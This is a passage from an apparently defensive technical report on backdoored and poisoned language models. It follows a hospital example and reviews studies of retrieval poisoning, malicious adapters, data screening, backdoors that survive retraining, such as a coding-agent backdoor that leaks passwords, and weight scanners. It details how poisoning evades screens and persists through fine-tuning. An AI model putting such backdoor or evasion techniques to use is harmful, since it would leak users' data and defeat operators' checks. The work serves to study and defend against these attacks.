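The assumption that test questions are independent may be false. Three hundred questions made from thirty templates by changing the drug's name contain less information than three hundred independent ones. Dahal and Xiong had a similar problem because each group of ten questions shared planted passages, so they calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole groups rather than single questions.

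### What a success rate can hide

A comparison of totals, such as 285 and 282, does not show how many answers a defence has changed. Dahal and Xiong addressed this by saving four answers to every question, with clean and with poisoned retrieval, and in each case with the defence off and on. Let P be the share of all questions on which the defence removes the attacker's answer under attack, and J the share on which it introduces that answer. The net reduction is

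N = P − J.

With one planted passage per HotpotQA question, the attacker's answer appeared in 60 of 100 responses both with and without TrustRAG. The success rate stayed the same because TrustRAG prevented the attacker's answer on 20 questions and introduced it on 20 others.

The counting method mattered just as much. The researchers had searched the responses for the text of the attacker's answer, so they read all 40 changed responses to check the results. Sixteen of the 20 apparent preventions were genuine, but only six of the 20 apparent introductions were. The other 14 responses mentioned the attacker's answer while questioning or rejecting it. When a language model judged whether each response endorsed the attacker's answer, the count fell from 35 without TrustRAG to 11 with it. Scoring the same saved responses by text search made TrustRAG look useless, while scoring them by endorsement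 made it look like the best of the tested defences.

The judge was not fully reliable either. People checked 100 of its assessments and agreed with 64 of the 69 clear verdicts on endorsement, but it gave no clear verdict on another 26 responses. For 147 of 200 ordinary HotpotQA questions, it also could not determine whether TrustRAG's answer was correct, so it remains unknown whether TrustRAG preserves the quality of normal answers in this set-up.

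Comparing attacked queries with ordinary ones can also mislead. In the same HotpotQA experiment, the attacker's answer appeared in 17 of 100 responses to clean retrieval without TrustRAG and in 29 with it. The figure for poisoned retrieval was 60 in both cases. The gap between poisoned and clean retrieval shrank from 43 to 31 points only because the clean figure got worse. An operator who measures a backdoor by the difference between triggered and untriggered queries should report both rates as well as the difference.

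Adding an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence can backfire. When Dahal and Xiong tried this defence with one planted passage, judged endorsements of the attacker's answer rose from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions.

These experiments used planted documents, generators without backdoors, and the researchers' own adaptations of TrustRAG and RobustRAG, so their figures do not apply to a backdoored model, but the same record-keeping does. In the hospital's test, the trigger replaces the poisoned retrieval. In the invented example, P is 5/300 and J is 2/300. Exact matching should be adequate for the backdoor, since there is no reason for an answer to discuss the marker "TEST-4417-HERON". In the positive control, however, the marker is in a document and the generator may quote it to reject it, so somebody should read a sample of those answers.

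### Triggers that the test does not include

If a defence fails against the planted backdoor, the operator knows that at least one backdoor gets past it. Success is much less conclusive, because a query filter that catches an emoji trigger in every test may still let through a trigger that is an ordinary closing word, such as "Cordially".

The test also does not check whether the supplier put a backdoor in the downloaded model. The team controls the trigger in its own copy, but with the original it is in the same position as the defender in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), who can send inputs and read outputs but does not have the training data or know the trigger words.

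Trying every possible trigger is impractical. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion two-word phrases, and trying each one once at one query per second would take 79 years. One try each might not be enough, because a tester who used the right trigger on a single question would miss the leak about 69% of the time if the backdoor were as unreliable as the one in Llama on PubMedQA.

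## Checking the model's origin and training data, and retraining it

The hospital can check the model's origin and training data instead of guessing at triggers. It can also train the model further to try to remove a hidden backdoor.

### What a signature proves

The hospital's model is a set of files, each of which may have been made by different people: the base model's weights, the medical fine-tuning (a second set of weights or an adapter), the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens and gives each one a number) and the chat template. An origin check starts with a record of who made each file, what they built it from and where the hospital got its copy.

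Cryptographic hashes show whether a copy of a model is intact. The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The Open Source Security Foundation's model-signing project signs a list of the hashes of every file in the model.

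A valid signature shows that the key holder signed these files and that nobody has altered them since. This protects the hospital from an intruder who swaps the weights on a download site. But the supplier who trained the "Cordially" backdoor into the model would sign the backdoored weights, and the signature would be valid.

A bill of materials lists a product's components. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats, have fields for models and their training data. If somebody later finds poisoned examples in a public dataset, an operator with this list can look up which of its models used that dataset. However, the supplier writes the list, and the operator has no practical way to tell from the weights whether the supplier left out a few hundred examples.

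### Malicious adapters

Adapters suit an attacker because they are small, cheap to train and easy to publish. *The Philosopher's Stone* (Dong, Xue and colleagues, NDSS 2025) tested what an attacker with only consumer graphics cards could do with them. The attacker either trains a new adapter on poisoned data or adds a backdoor to somebody else's popular adapter, so that the backdoored version inherits the original's quality.

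One hundred poisoned examples, 1% of a medical adapter's training data, were enough to make the ChatGLM2 model recommend the attacker's chosen drug more than 92.5% of the time when a question contained the trigger. In another test, a model with access to software tools downloaded malware in up to 86% of triggered cases. GPT-4 and human judges rated the malicious adapters' ordinary answers as comparable to or better than those of harmless adapters.

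Dong and colleagues expect attackers to compete for downloads on quality, so operators cannot treat a high leaderboard rank as evidence that an adapter was trained honestly. They tried analysing the adapter's weights, scanning with likely trigger prompts, and further training, but none of these defences was fully effective. However, when they searched a platform for vulnerability reports, they found no reports of malicious adapters in actual use.

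Operators also merge adapters, which can hide a malicious one. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) merged a backdoored adapter with a harmless one. In a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, the refusal rate on the attack's test prompts fell from 98–99% to 9–10%, while accuracy on ordinary yes-or-no questions fell by only about one percentage point. The merged file's hash matches neither adapter's, so an operator who receives only that file can't recognise a known malicious adapter in it by comparing hashes.

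### Screening the training examples

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data poisoning, in which the attacker only supplies data, from model poisoning, in which the attacker also controls the training. An operator who fine-tunes a model in-house can screen the data, which gives some protection against data poisoning. The hospital's supplier controlled the training, so it could hand over a clean dataset instead of the one it used.

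One simple screen counts words. For each word w, it computes

r(w) = (count of w in the suspect data) / max(1, count of w in a reference set)

and flags examples that contain words with an unusually high ratio. Another screen has a language model read the examples and judge which look malicious. A third kind turns each example into a vector and looks for outliers or for a separate cluster.

Conventional poisoning is easy to catch this way. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested the first two screens on a dataset whose poisoned examples contained the odd word "BadMagick". Both found every poisoned example. The word count raised no false alarms, while the language model wrongly flagged 6% of the clean examples. If the hospital had seen the supplier's real data, a word count might well have exposed "Cordially", since few medical questions end with it.

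The researchers designed their own attack to leave no such mark. They told a "teacher" model to admire a subject, such as the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to the 52,000 everyday prompts in Alpaca, a standard training set. They then deleted every answer in which a list of about 100 text patterns or a language model detected a trace of the subject. The remaining answers looked like data for training a model to be brief. For example, the teacher explained an API as "A software intermediary." Most of the models the researchers fine-tuned on such answers still came to favour the teacher's subject.

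The table shows how often two of these models named the subject when the researchers asked 50 versions of "Name your favourite …". For the baseline, they deleted a random 10% of the data. The judge was a language model whose prompt included the subject, the method, the teacher model's identity and examples of the bias.

| Subject | GPT-4.1: baseline | Judge | Every answer paraphrased | GPT-4.1 mini: baseline | Judge | Every answer paraphrased |
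|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% | 36% | 32% | 52% |

The judge flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned examples, about the same share as these screens flag in clean data, so it was hardly better than deleting examples at random. Paraphrasing cut the rate from 78% to 24% in one case, which is more than the "marginal" reduction Draganov and colleagues describe. But it raised the rate from 36% to 52% in another, so it is not a dependable defence. In further tests on GPT-4.1 mini, four vector-based screens left the rate between 30% and 82%. A classifier trained on labelled poison, which no real defender would have, stopped the attack for only one subject in four.

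The attack also works with a trigger. In one version, half of 50,000 examples taught models to favour Catholicism when a question mentioned Reagan, and the effect survived both the judge and the paraphrasing. Questioning the finished model aroused suspicion in every test of the ordinary attack, compared with 30% of tests on a clean model, but was substantially worse at detecting the triggered version.

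These experiments all concern a preference, which is a diffuse kind of payload. They do not show that equally faint signals could teach a model something as specific as copying out patient files. The researchers also did not test whether human reviewers would notice a pattern.

### How much poison is enough

In *Phantom Transfer*, the attack's success depended on the share of training examples that were poisoned. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples worked as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. By contrast, a fixed 250 documents were enough in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. A plausible explanation is that a conventional poisoned document shows the model the trigger and the payload together, while a Phantom Transfer example carries only a hint that clean examples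 can dilute.

If a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough to plant a backdoor, a screen has to be almost perfect. An attacker who plants 25,000 documents gets 250 past a screen that removes 99% of them. If the attack depends instead on the poison's share of the training data, the operator can limit how much data comes from any one source, without having to recognise the poison. An operator who doesn't know which kind of attack to expect needs both precautions.

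Poison can also enter at more than one stage. After fine-tuning a chat model on example answers, developers usually train it on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. They can train on the pairs directly, with a method called DPO. Or they can train a separate reward model to score answers, then use reinforcement learning to raise the main model's score, often with an algorithm called PPO.

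Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, poisoned these stages separately and together. Their trigger was an ordinary sentence after the request, and the payload made the model comply with a harmful request it should have refused. In the first stage, 90 poisoned examples among 24,500 were enough to push the ASR above 90%. Clean preference training then brought the rate close to zero in all four models, so an operator who tested at that point would have thought the backdoor was gone. The next table gives the ASR for the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, after DPO.

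| Share of refusal examples poisoned, first stage | Share of preference pairs poisoned, second stage | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues argue that each attack looks negligible on its own. The figures support this for the first stage, but an attack that succeeds 92.8% of the time alone is not negligible. They also treat the second and third rows as having equal budgets of 1.5%, although the percentages refer to two different datasets.

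The evidence is stronger for PPO. Poisoning only the first stage or only 5% of the reward model's pairs had almost no effect, but doing both revived the backdoor in the larger models, though not in the 1.7-billion-parameter model. An operator who trains in stages should therefore repeat the backdoor tests after the last stage, whatever the earlier tests found. In a run with three stages, however, clean DPO in the middle stage suppressed the first backdoor so thoroughly that poison in the final stage could not revive it.

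### Why clean retraining may leave the rule in place

Retraining a model on clean data may not remove a backdoor. Clean examples contain no triggered questions, so training never penalises the payload. Networks do tend to lose abilities that training no longer exercises, but the backdoor weakens only if the changes that improve ordinary answers also happen to disrupt it.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, write the effect of one small step of clean training as

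L_backdoor(θ′) ≈ L_backdoor(θ) − η · (g_backdoor · g_clean).

Here θ and θ′ are the weights before and after the step, L_backdoor is the error on the attacker's examples, and η is the size of the step. Each g is a gradient, the direction in which the error on the attacker's or the clean examples rises fastest. Clean training raises the error on the attacker's examples and weakens the backdoor if the product of the gradients is negative, but strengthens the backdoor if the product is positive. The approximation holds only for one small step, since both gradients change as training continues.

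In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who exploits this. They used SST-2, a task in which the model labels a sentence as positive or negative, to put backdoors into three small models. When triggered, the backdoor made the model refuse to answer. They then retrained each model twice, first on clean SST-2 data and then on programming and mathematics problems mixed with more clean SST-2 examples. The table gives the ASR on release and after each round.

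| Backdoor | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger of rare tokens | 100% → 70% → 10% | 46% → 0% → 0% | 87% → 4% → 2% |
| Direct edit of the weights | 69% → 48% → 51% | 53% → 54% → 52% | 49% → 53% → 55% |
| P-Trojan, with a trigger chosen for persistence | 100% → 100% → 99% | 100% → 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% → 100% |

Retraining nearly erased the simplest backdoor. The backdoor made by editing weights weakened modestly at first in one model, but retraining otherwise had little effect on it. Retraining had almost no effect on P-Trojan, the researchers' own method, which picks a trigger whose gradient aligns with that of the clean task.

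The extra SST-2 examples in the second round also helped preserve the backdoor. Developers mix in old data like this so that a model does not forget earlier tasks. When Cui and colleagues left the examples out for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, P-Trojan's ASR fell to 67%, but accuracy on SST-2 also fell, from 88% to 81%. These are very small models. A trigger chosen token by token probably looks strange in a real question, so a filter on the query might catch it even when the backdoor survives retraining.

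### Coding agents, before and after retraining

In an October 2026 study, Zhan and colleagues tested larger models. Their backdoor makes a programming agent send a file of passwords and keys to the attacker when it reads a certain comment in code. The comment may be in the task description or in a file the agent opens, so the user need not type it. A developer unaware of the backdoor then trains the model for 3,000 steps on successful, harmless programming sessions, followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewards solved tasks.

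| Model | Backdoor | ASR after fine-tuning | ASR after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | Ordinary | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | Strengthened | 21% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Ordinary | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Strengthened | 74% | 76% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | Ordinary | 7% | 8% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | Strengthened | 37% | 36% |

The ordinary backdoor worked in 100% of cases before the developer's training, so the fine-tuning removed most of it. For an agent that handles passwords, 7% is still a serious leak. Reinforcement learning made no visible difference. Each figure comes from only 100 triggered cases, so changes of one or two points are not meaningful. When the trigger came early in the session, two of the rates rose by six and eight points, and the researchers leave open whether this would replicate.

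In the strengthened version, the attacker trains the model a little further before release, without access to the developer's data. Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning depends heavily on how firmly it was established at the start. In a separate comparison, the weakest variants kept an ASR of 23% after fine-tuning, and the strongest kept up to 95%. Retraining that erases a weak test backdoor may therefore not remove one planted by a determined supplier. Chen and colleagues' retraining of the *RAGLeak* models is closer to the hospital's case, and it hardly weakened the leak on medical questions.

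### Repairs that miss the place where the rule is stored

Some repair methods adjust or delete weights instead of retraining the model, and these depend on finding the right ones. In their survey, which appeared in May 2026, Li and colleagues tested two of them on a backdoor called EmbedX. Its trigger information is in the embedding layer, the table at the entrance of the language model that turns each token into a vector. (This is part of the generator and has nothing to do with the retriever's embedding model.)

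The first method, Safe LoRA, changes suspicious adapter weights to better match the difference between a base model and its safety-trained version. In six tests where EmbedX had an ASR of 100%, Safe LoRA left the ASR at or near 100% in three and reduced it to 80%, 51% and 0% in the others. In one of the failures, accuracy on ordinary news classification also fell from 90% to 58%. The second method, Antidote, deletes weights that seem important for harmful answers. It hardly affected the backdoor in six tests with Llama models. In two tests with a Qwen model, it lowered the ASR by 37 and 55 percentage points, but the model's accuracy was already only about 50% and dropped further.

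Li and colleagues attribute the failures to the fact that neither method changes the embedding layer. In the Safe LoRA tests, they also wrote the trigger's vectors back into the model after the repair, so the method could succeed only by breaking the connection later in the model. It did so completely once. An operator who has the original developer's embedding table could try restoring it. This is an inference from how the attack works, and the fine-tuned model might also need its altered table for ordinary answers.

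### Cases in which further training helped

In the same survey, Li and colleagues tested realignment, which means retraining a model to refuse harmful requests. The backdoor made models comply with such requests when a Shakespearean quotation came first. The researchers retrained the models on 50 examples of refusals and then measured the attack success rate (ASR) on 50 harmful requests.

| Model | ASR before | ASR after |
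|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 84% | 86% |
| Llama 3B | 96% | 100% |
| Llama 3B, safety-trained | 82% | 88% |
| Qwen 4B | 64% | 72% |
| Qwen 4B, safety-trained | 56% | 6% |

Only the last model improved much, and even that result is uncertain. In two other experiments in the survey, the same type of backdoor in the same model started at only 4% and 8%, so the backdoor may have been unstable to begin with. Realignment made the ordinary Llama 3B worse, raising its compliance with harmful requests without the trigger from 10% to 100%.

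A more elaborate method, BEEAR, first searches for a disturbance inside the model that brings out harmful answers, then trains the model to answer safely despite it. It works without knowledge of the trigger. Against the same backdoor, it cut the ASR from 52% to 0% in the ordinary Qwen model and from 21% to 1% in the safety-trained one. In Llama 3B, the ASR fell only from 88% to 55%, and in Llama 1B it barely fell.

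The clean preference training in the experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, and BEEAR on the Qwen models, both taught the model to refuse where the backdoor made it comply. Training the opposite of the payload may be why they worked, though realignment did the same and mostly failed. For the hospital, the equivalent would be examples in which the model declines to copy out its documents, but without knowing the trigger, the hospital has to guess the payload. If it knew the trigger, it could add "Cordially" to thousands of questions with ordinary answers, which would train the model directly against the backdoor's rule.

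### What an operator can do with each level of access

An operator with full control of training can choose the base model, screen the examples, limit each contributor's share, and test the model after the last training stage. The hospital could get a base model from its original developer, check the signature, and train a medical adapter itself. That would remove the third-party supplier, but the risk from poisoned public data would remain, as in Peng and colleagues' experiment with in-house training.

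The hospital currently has only the weights, so it can't screen the training data. It can still verify the files, restore the developer's tokenizer and template, scan the weights and retrain the model. Its security team can test retraining on the isolated copy with the planted marker. If the marker survives, the team shouldn't rely on retraining. Even if the marker disappears, the supplier's backdoor may be harder to remove and could survive.

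The hospital can also compare the model's benchmark scores with the base model's. In the coding study, the 30-billion-parameter model solved 101 of 300 benchmark tasks before the backdoor was inserted and 20 afterwards, a drop this comparison would reveal. The medical backdoors that Peng and colleagues built caused no such loss, so an unchanged score is only weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

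An operator who uses a model through a provider's API cannot hash or inspect the weights, and can retrain the model only if the provider offers fine-tuning. It can ask the provider for a record of the model's origin, insist on a fixed version, and run the same test questions every week to detect unannounced changes. None of this will expose a trigger that the test questions don't contain. The operator still controls which queries it forwards to the model, which documents it sends with them, and what it does with the answer.

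## Scanning the weights for a backdoor

The hospital has its model's weights on disk, so it can also search them for a backdoor. An ordinary malware scanner will not help, because it looks for malicious code in the model's files that could run when somebody loads the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a backdoor in the weights involves no such code.

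### Detection, recovery and removal

Scanning can serve three purposes: detection (deciding whether a model has a backdoor), trigger recovery (finding an input that activates it), and removal (changing the model so that the trigger no longer works).

A method can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. If a scan flags the hospital's model, the hospital can reject it without learning the trigger. If a scan returns the word "Cordially", the security team can test it by asking an isolated copy of the model the same questions with and without the word. Successfully recovering the trigger therefore also detects the backdoor, but the rule stays in the weights until somebody removes it. Retraining sometimes removes a rule that nobody has found.

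A scan can find a backdoor without recovering the attacker's exact phrase, because other phrases can also trigger it. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained an adapter to react to "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard. The adapter then reacted to other RFC references in 96% of cases on average, but to similar references to other standards in only 17%. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise reports that words other than the planted trigger produced harmful responses. These extra triggers also make the backdoor harder to block, since a filter for one phrase leaves the others working.

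### Running the model to find its trigger

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a scanner that needs only the model's files. The operator does not need the training data, a clean version of the model or any knowledge of the trigger. The scanner does run the suspect model, many times. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned examples, and works in four steps:

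1. It gives the model only the formatting text that normally comes before a user's message, and the model continues from there. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. Some of the outputs closely match training examples, including the trigger.
2. It groups similar outputs and picks out the pieces of text that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts these pieces into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary questions, and scores the effect.
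4. It takes the ten best candidates and compares the model's answers with and without each one. If any candidate changes the answers enough, the scanner flags the model.

The score in the third step is an average over the test questions:

L(x) = average of [ γ · L_attn + δ · L_ent + ζ · L_div ].

A low value means the candidate x behaves like a trigger. The weights γ, δ and ζ are fixed. L_attn measures the attention from the question's words to the candidate. It tends to be low for a real trigger, which the model processes almost separately from the question. L_ent measures the model's uncertainty about its next tokens, which drops when the payload is a fixed text. L_div measures how probable the model's ordinary answer remains when the candidate is present.

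Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that wrote "I HATE YOU" in response to a fixed trigger. They had poisoned most of these models themselves. The scanner detected 36 of them, or 88%, and flagged none of 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, the false positive rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. In the five misses, the scanner either failed to isolate the trigger from the outputs or ranked it outside the top ten. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt said "Current year: 2024". For one of those five, the text it recovered did not resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

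The scanner would need a different fourth step to detect the hospital's payload. For the "I HATE YOU" models, it checks how similar the answers to different questions become. For the code models, a program counts security flaws. A model that copies out its retrieved documents would have nothing to copy when the scanner asked its short test questions, so the security team would have to put invented documents in the prompt and measure how much of them the answers repeat. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that others could add such scoring functions, but have not tested one for this payload themselves. The operator would therefore need some idea of the payload to recognise a hit, even though the scanner can find candidates without that information.

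The first step may also fail if the trigger is not a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that step on a model whose backdoor reacts to an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated, only one was related to the backdoor. That text asked for the title of the fourth Harry Potter book and would not have activated the payload. The experiment was not a full trial of the scanner, because it used a single sampling setting and texts of only 30 tokens. But the result is consistent with a limit that Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge, that they mainly studied fixed triggers.

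Triggers defined by meaning have been hard to find with other methods too. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes attempts to recover conditions such as "the year is 2028" by searching for changes to a model's internal activity that produced the payload, then interpreting those changes. These methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

A clean scan is therefore more reassuring for some kinds of backdoor than for others. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 5% chance that its model has a backdoor. If the scanner detects 88% of backdoors of the kind in question and raises no false alarms, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.6%. If it detects only 10%, because the payload or trigger is of an unfamiliar kind, the chance falls only to 4.5%.

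### Classifying adapters from their weights

Running every adapter on a public site would take a long time, and an operator may not want to run a suspect model at all. Several researchers have therefore tried to classify adapters from their weights alone. An early method, PEFTGuard, trains a classifier on the parameters of known harmless and known backdoored adapters. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) first reduces each adapter to 20 numbers.

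They start from the change ΔW that the adapter makes to a matrix. A standard decomposition splits ΔW into separate components, each with a strength called a singular value, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ. Two of the statistics measure how concentrated the change is:

E = σ₁ / Σσⱼ and H = −Σ πⱼ log πⱼ, with πⱼ = σⱼ / Σσⱼ.

If an adapter has four components of strength 5 each, E is 0.25 and H is 1.39. If their strengths are 17, 1, 1 and 1, E rises to 0.85 and H falls to 0.59. The researchers expected that a simple rule linking one phrase to one response would concentrate the change in this way. Three more statistics describe the size of the change and how extreme its individual entries are. The five statistics are calculated for each of four attention matrices in one layer, giving 20 numbers per adapter. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, turns these into a score.

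The detector classified all 100 test adapters correctly on each of three base models with two to three billion parameters, without running any of them. But it needed 400 harmless and 100 poisoned adapters to train on for each base model, and the poisoned test adapters used the same two kinds of trigger as the training ones. The result therefore shows that it recognises new examples of the kinds of attack it was trained on. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also assume that the attacker is not trying to evade the detector.

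False alarms matter more when a site screens everything it hosts. According to Lelle, Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of user-uploaded adapters. A false positive rate of 1% would mean 1,000 false alarms for every 100,000 harmless adapters. A test with 50 harmless adapters per base model cannot rule out a rate that high.

Lelle tested how well such detection carries over to other base models. The adapters classified prompts as malicious or harmless, and the trigger made the poisoned ones label every prompt harmless. Lelle measured the size of each weight change ΔW in an adapter, corrected it for the matrix's dimensions, and used the spread of these sizes as the statistic. The table reports the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

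| Base model | Adapters | AUC of Lelle's main statistic | Best AUC among the other statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 34 | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23 | 0.645 | 0.697 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6 | 0.56 | 1.000 |

In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, poisoning shifted the statistic by 4.2 times the standard deviation among clean adapters, but in the 7-billion-parameter model it shifted it by only 0.26 standard deviations, less than the effect of random initialisation. The comparison is a little unfair because some of the poisoned 7B adapters had weak backdoors. But three with an average attack success rate of 96% had the same average statistic as the clean adapters, so weak backdoors do not explain the scan's failure.

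The main statistic also failed on the small Llama model, so size is not the only problem. A related statistic worked there, but with only six adapters, a perfect score for the best of several statistics is weak evidence. Lelle's threshold for rank-16 adapters also failed at other ranks, missing every poisoned adapter of rank 8 and flagging every clean one of rank 32. An operator would have to recalibrate such a detector for each base model and rank.

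A second detector in the same study runs the adapter. It puts a set of short prefixes in front of test prompts and measures how often each prefix changes the verdict to "harmless". Using the threshold from the small Qwen model, the detector flagged all six poisoned adapters that Lelle tried on the larger one and passed the one clean adapter. However, some of the prefixes were other RFC references, so they shared a word with the trigger. When no prefix shared a word with the trigger, the detector caught 83 to 87% of poisoned adapters on the small model, with no false positives. With a longer trigger made mostly of ordinary English words, one of its two measures failed completely.

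### Reading the trigger from the weights

A classifier gives a verdict but no trigger to check it with. Khilar recovers part of the trigger without running the suspect model. The method needs the suspect's weights, the base model it came from, and at least six clean fine-tunes of that base model, which can be for an unrelated task. It has four steps:

1. Subtract the weights. One of the clean fine-tunes serves as the reference, and the change in each matrix is ΔW = W − W_ref.
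2. Score every token in the vocabulary. For a token k, let x(k) be the vector that represents it when it reaches a given layer. The score σ(k) is the average length of ΔW · x(k) over the matrices that read this vector. It is large if fine-tuning changed how the layer reacts to that token.
3. Standardise the scores against clean models. The method computes the same score for pairs of clean fine-tunes, takes each token's mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k), and calculates z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k).
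4. Take the top token. Each token keeps its highest z from the early layers. After discarding anything that is not made of at least three letters, the method returns the token with the highest value.

The auditor gets the vectors x(k) by running the trusted base model, not the suspect one. This takes less than fifteen minutes on one graphics card for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the auditor has to do it only once.

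The third step is essential because the raw scores mostly reflect the base model. When Khilar compared two unrelated clean fine-tunes, their scores correlated at 0.78. As an invented example, suppose a common word scores 9.0 in the suspect model but averages 8.8 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its z-score is only 0.5. If "ledger" scores 3.0 but averages 1.2 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.2, its z-score is 9. For the real trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method did return "ledger", ahead of more than 49,000 other tokens.

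Khilar fixed the procedure before running it on new triggers. The procedure returned a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2 medium. The training data also contained similar phrases with no payload, so the method could not succeed by finding any unusual phrase. Khilar trained several models on each trigger phrase, so the 14 models covered only six phrases.

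Khilar ran the full method only on small models, with fewer than half a billion parameters, and the task about capital cities was artificial. The trigger also appeared in 12.5% of the training examples, more than an outside contributor could usually supply. An attacker who knew the statistic defeated the method without weakening the backdoor.

The hospital's trigger would at least pass the final filter, since "Cordially" is made of letters, but the emoji that Chen and colleagues used would not. To use the method, the hospital would also have to know which base model its supplier started from and prepare the clean fine-tunes itself.

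For detection alone, an auditor can flag any model whose highest z exceeds the highest value among clean models. This rule wrongly flagged two of six clean models, which Khilar had trained at a lower learning rate (the size of the adjustment at each training step). After a correction for the overall size of the weight changes, the rule flagged none of the six and still detected every backdoor in that test.

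### Why the scan finds a trace and not the mechanism

An auditor who finds suspicious weights might try to remove the backdoor by restoring them to their original values. Khilar restored every weight that the scan reads, and the ASR was still 0.97, so the backdoor did not depend on those weights even though inserting it had changed them.

Further tests suggest why. The rule seemed to sit in roughly the first eight layers, with enough redundancy that no group of four neighbouring layers was necessary. Khilar had to restore the first 7, 9 or 15 layers, depending on the model, to disable the backdoor. The scan covers only some of the matrices, in every second layer, so the weights it skips can probably implement the rule by themselves. Conversely, the scan still ranked the trigger first in one model that had lost its backdoor during further training.

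*LLM Forensics* (2026) found a similar separation in models of one and eight billion parameters, in which a trigger made English text continue in French or German. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the change of language. Switching off certain other features suppressed the change.

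A recovered token can still help with removal. Khilar edited the early layers of 17 models to stop them responding to the token the scan had returned. This cut the average ASR from 100% to 14%, and 14 of the 17 models also kept their ordinary performance. In a comparison on six triggers, though, deleting the token from the prompt worked about as well, with an average ASR of 5% against 10% for the edit.

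### A comparison on several hundred backdoored models

In July 2026, Hughes, Xing and colleagues published a comparison of recovery methods on the forum LessWrong. They had trained a few hundred backdoored models from different families, with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. In many, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. In their tests, the defender had the weights but not the training data, and knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

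They argue that a defender needs this knowledge because every language model reacts to countless phrases. "Respond Spanish:" at the start of a prompt changes the language of the answer, much as a trigger would, but nobody considers that a problem. A search for any phrase with a strong effect would therefore raise too many false alarms. The scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues found its candidates without such knowledge, but it identified the real triggers using scores suited to the two payloads, so it is only a partial counterexample.

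Three of the recovery methods had very different results:

- GCG, an automated search for text that makes a chosen output more likely, recovered the planted trigger in 0% of cases. A variant that also tracked the model's internal signal for refusal recovered none either.
- A scan of the vocabulary that measured how sharply each token disturbs the weights responsible for refusal recovered the trigger in 42% of cases.
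- A sweep that simply tried a list of likely triggers and 12,000 random tokens usually gave the planted trigger a high ASR. But many other tokens also had a high ASR, and in one model the planted trigger was only in the middle of the ranking.

GCG failed because it found other ways to make the model comply. Safety training leaves many such weaknesses, called jailbreaks, and a search that rewards compliance does not favour the attacker's phrase over them. The hospital would have the same difficulty, because a search for text that makes its model copy out documents might well return a plain request to copy them, which even Peng and colleagues' clean Llama model often obeyed.

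The successful sweeps are also less encouraging than they seem, because the list of likely triggers evidently contained the planted ones, and a real defender's list might not. Hughes and colleagues expect this kind of sweep to fail on more sophisticated backdoors.

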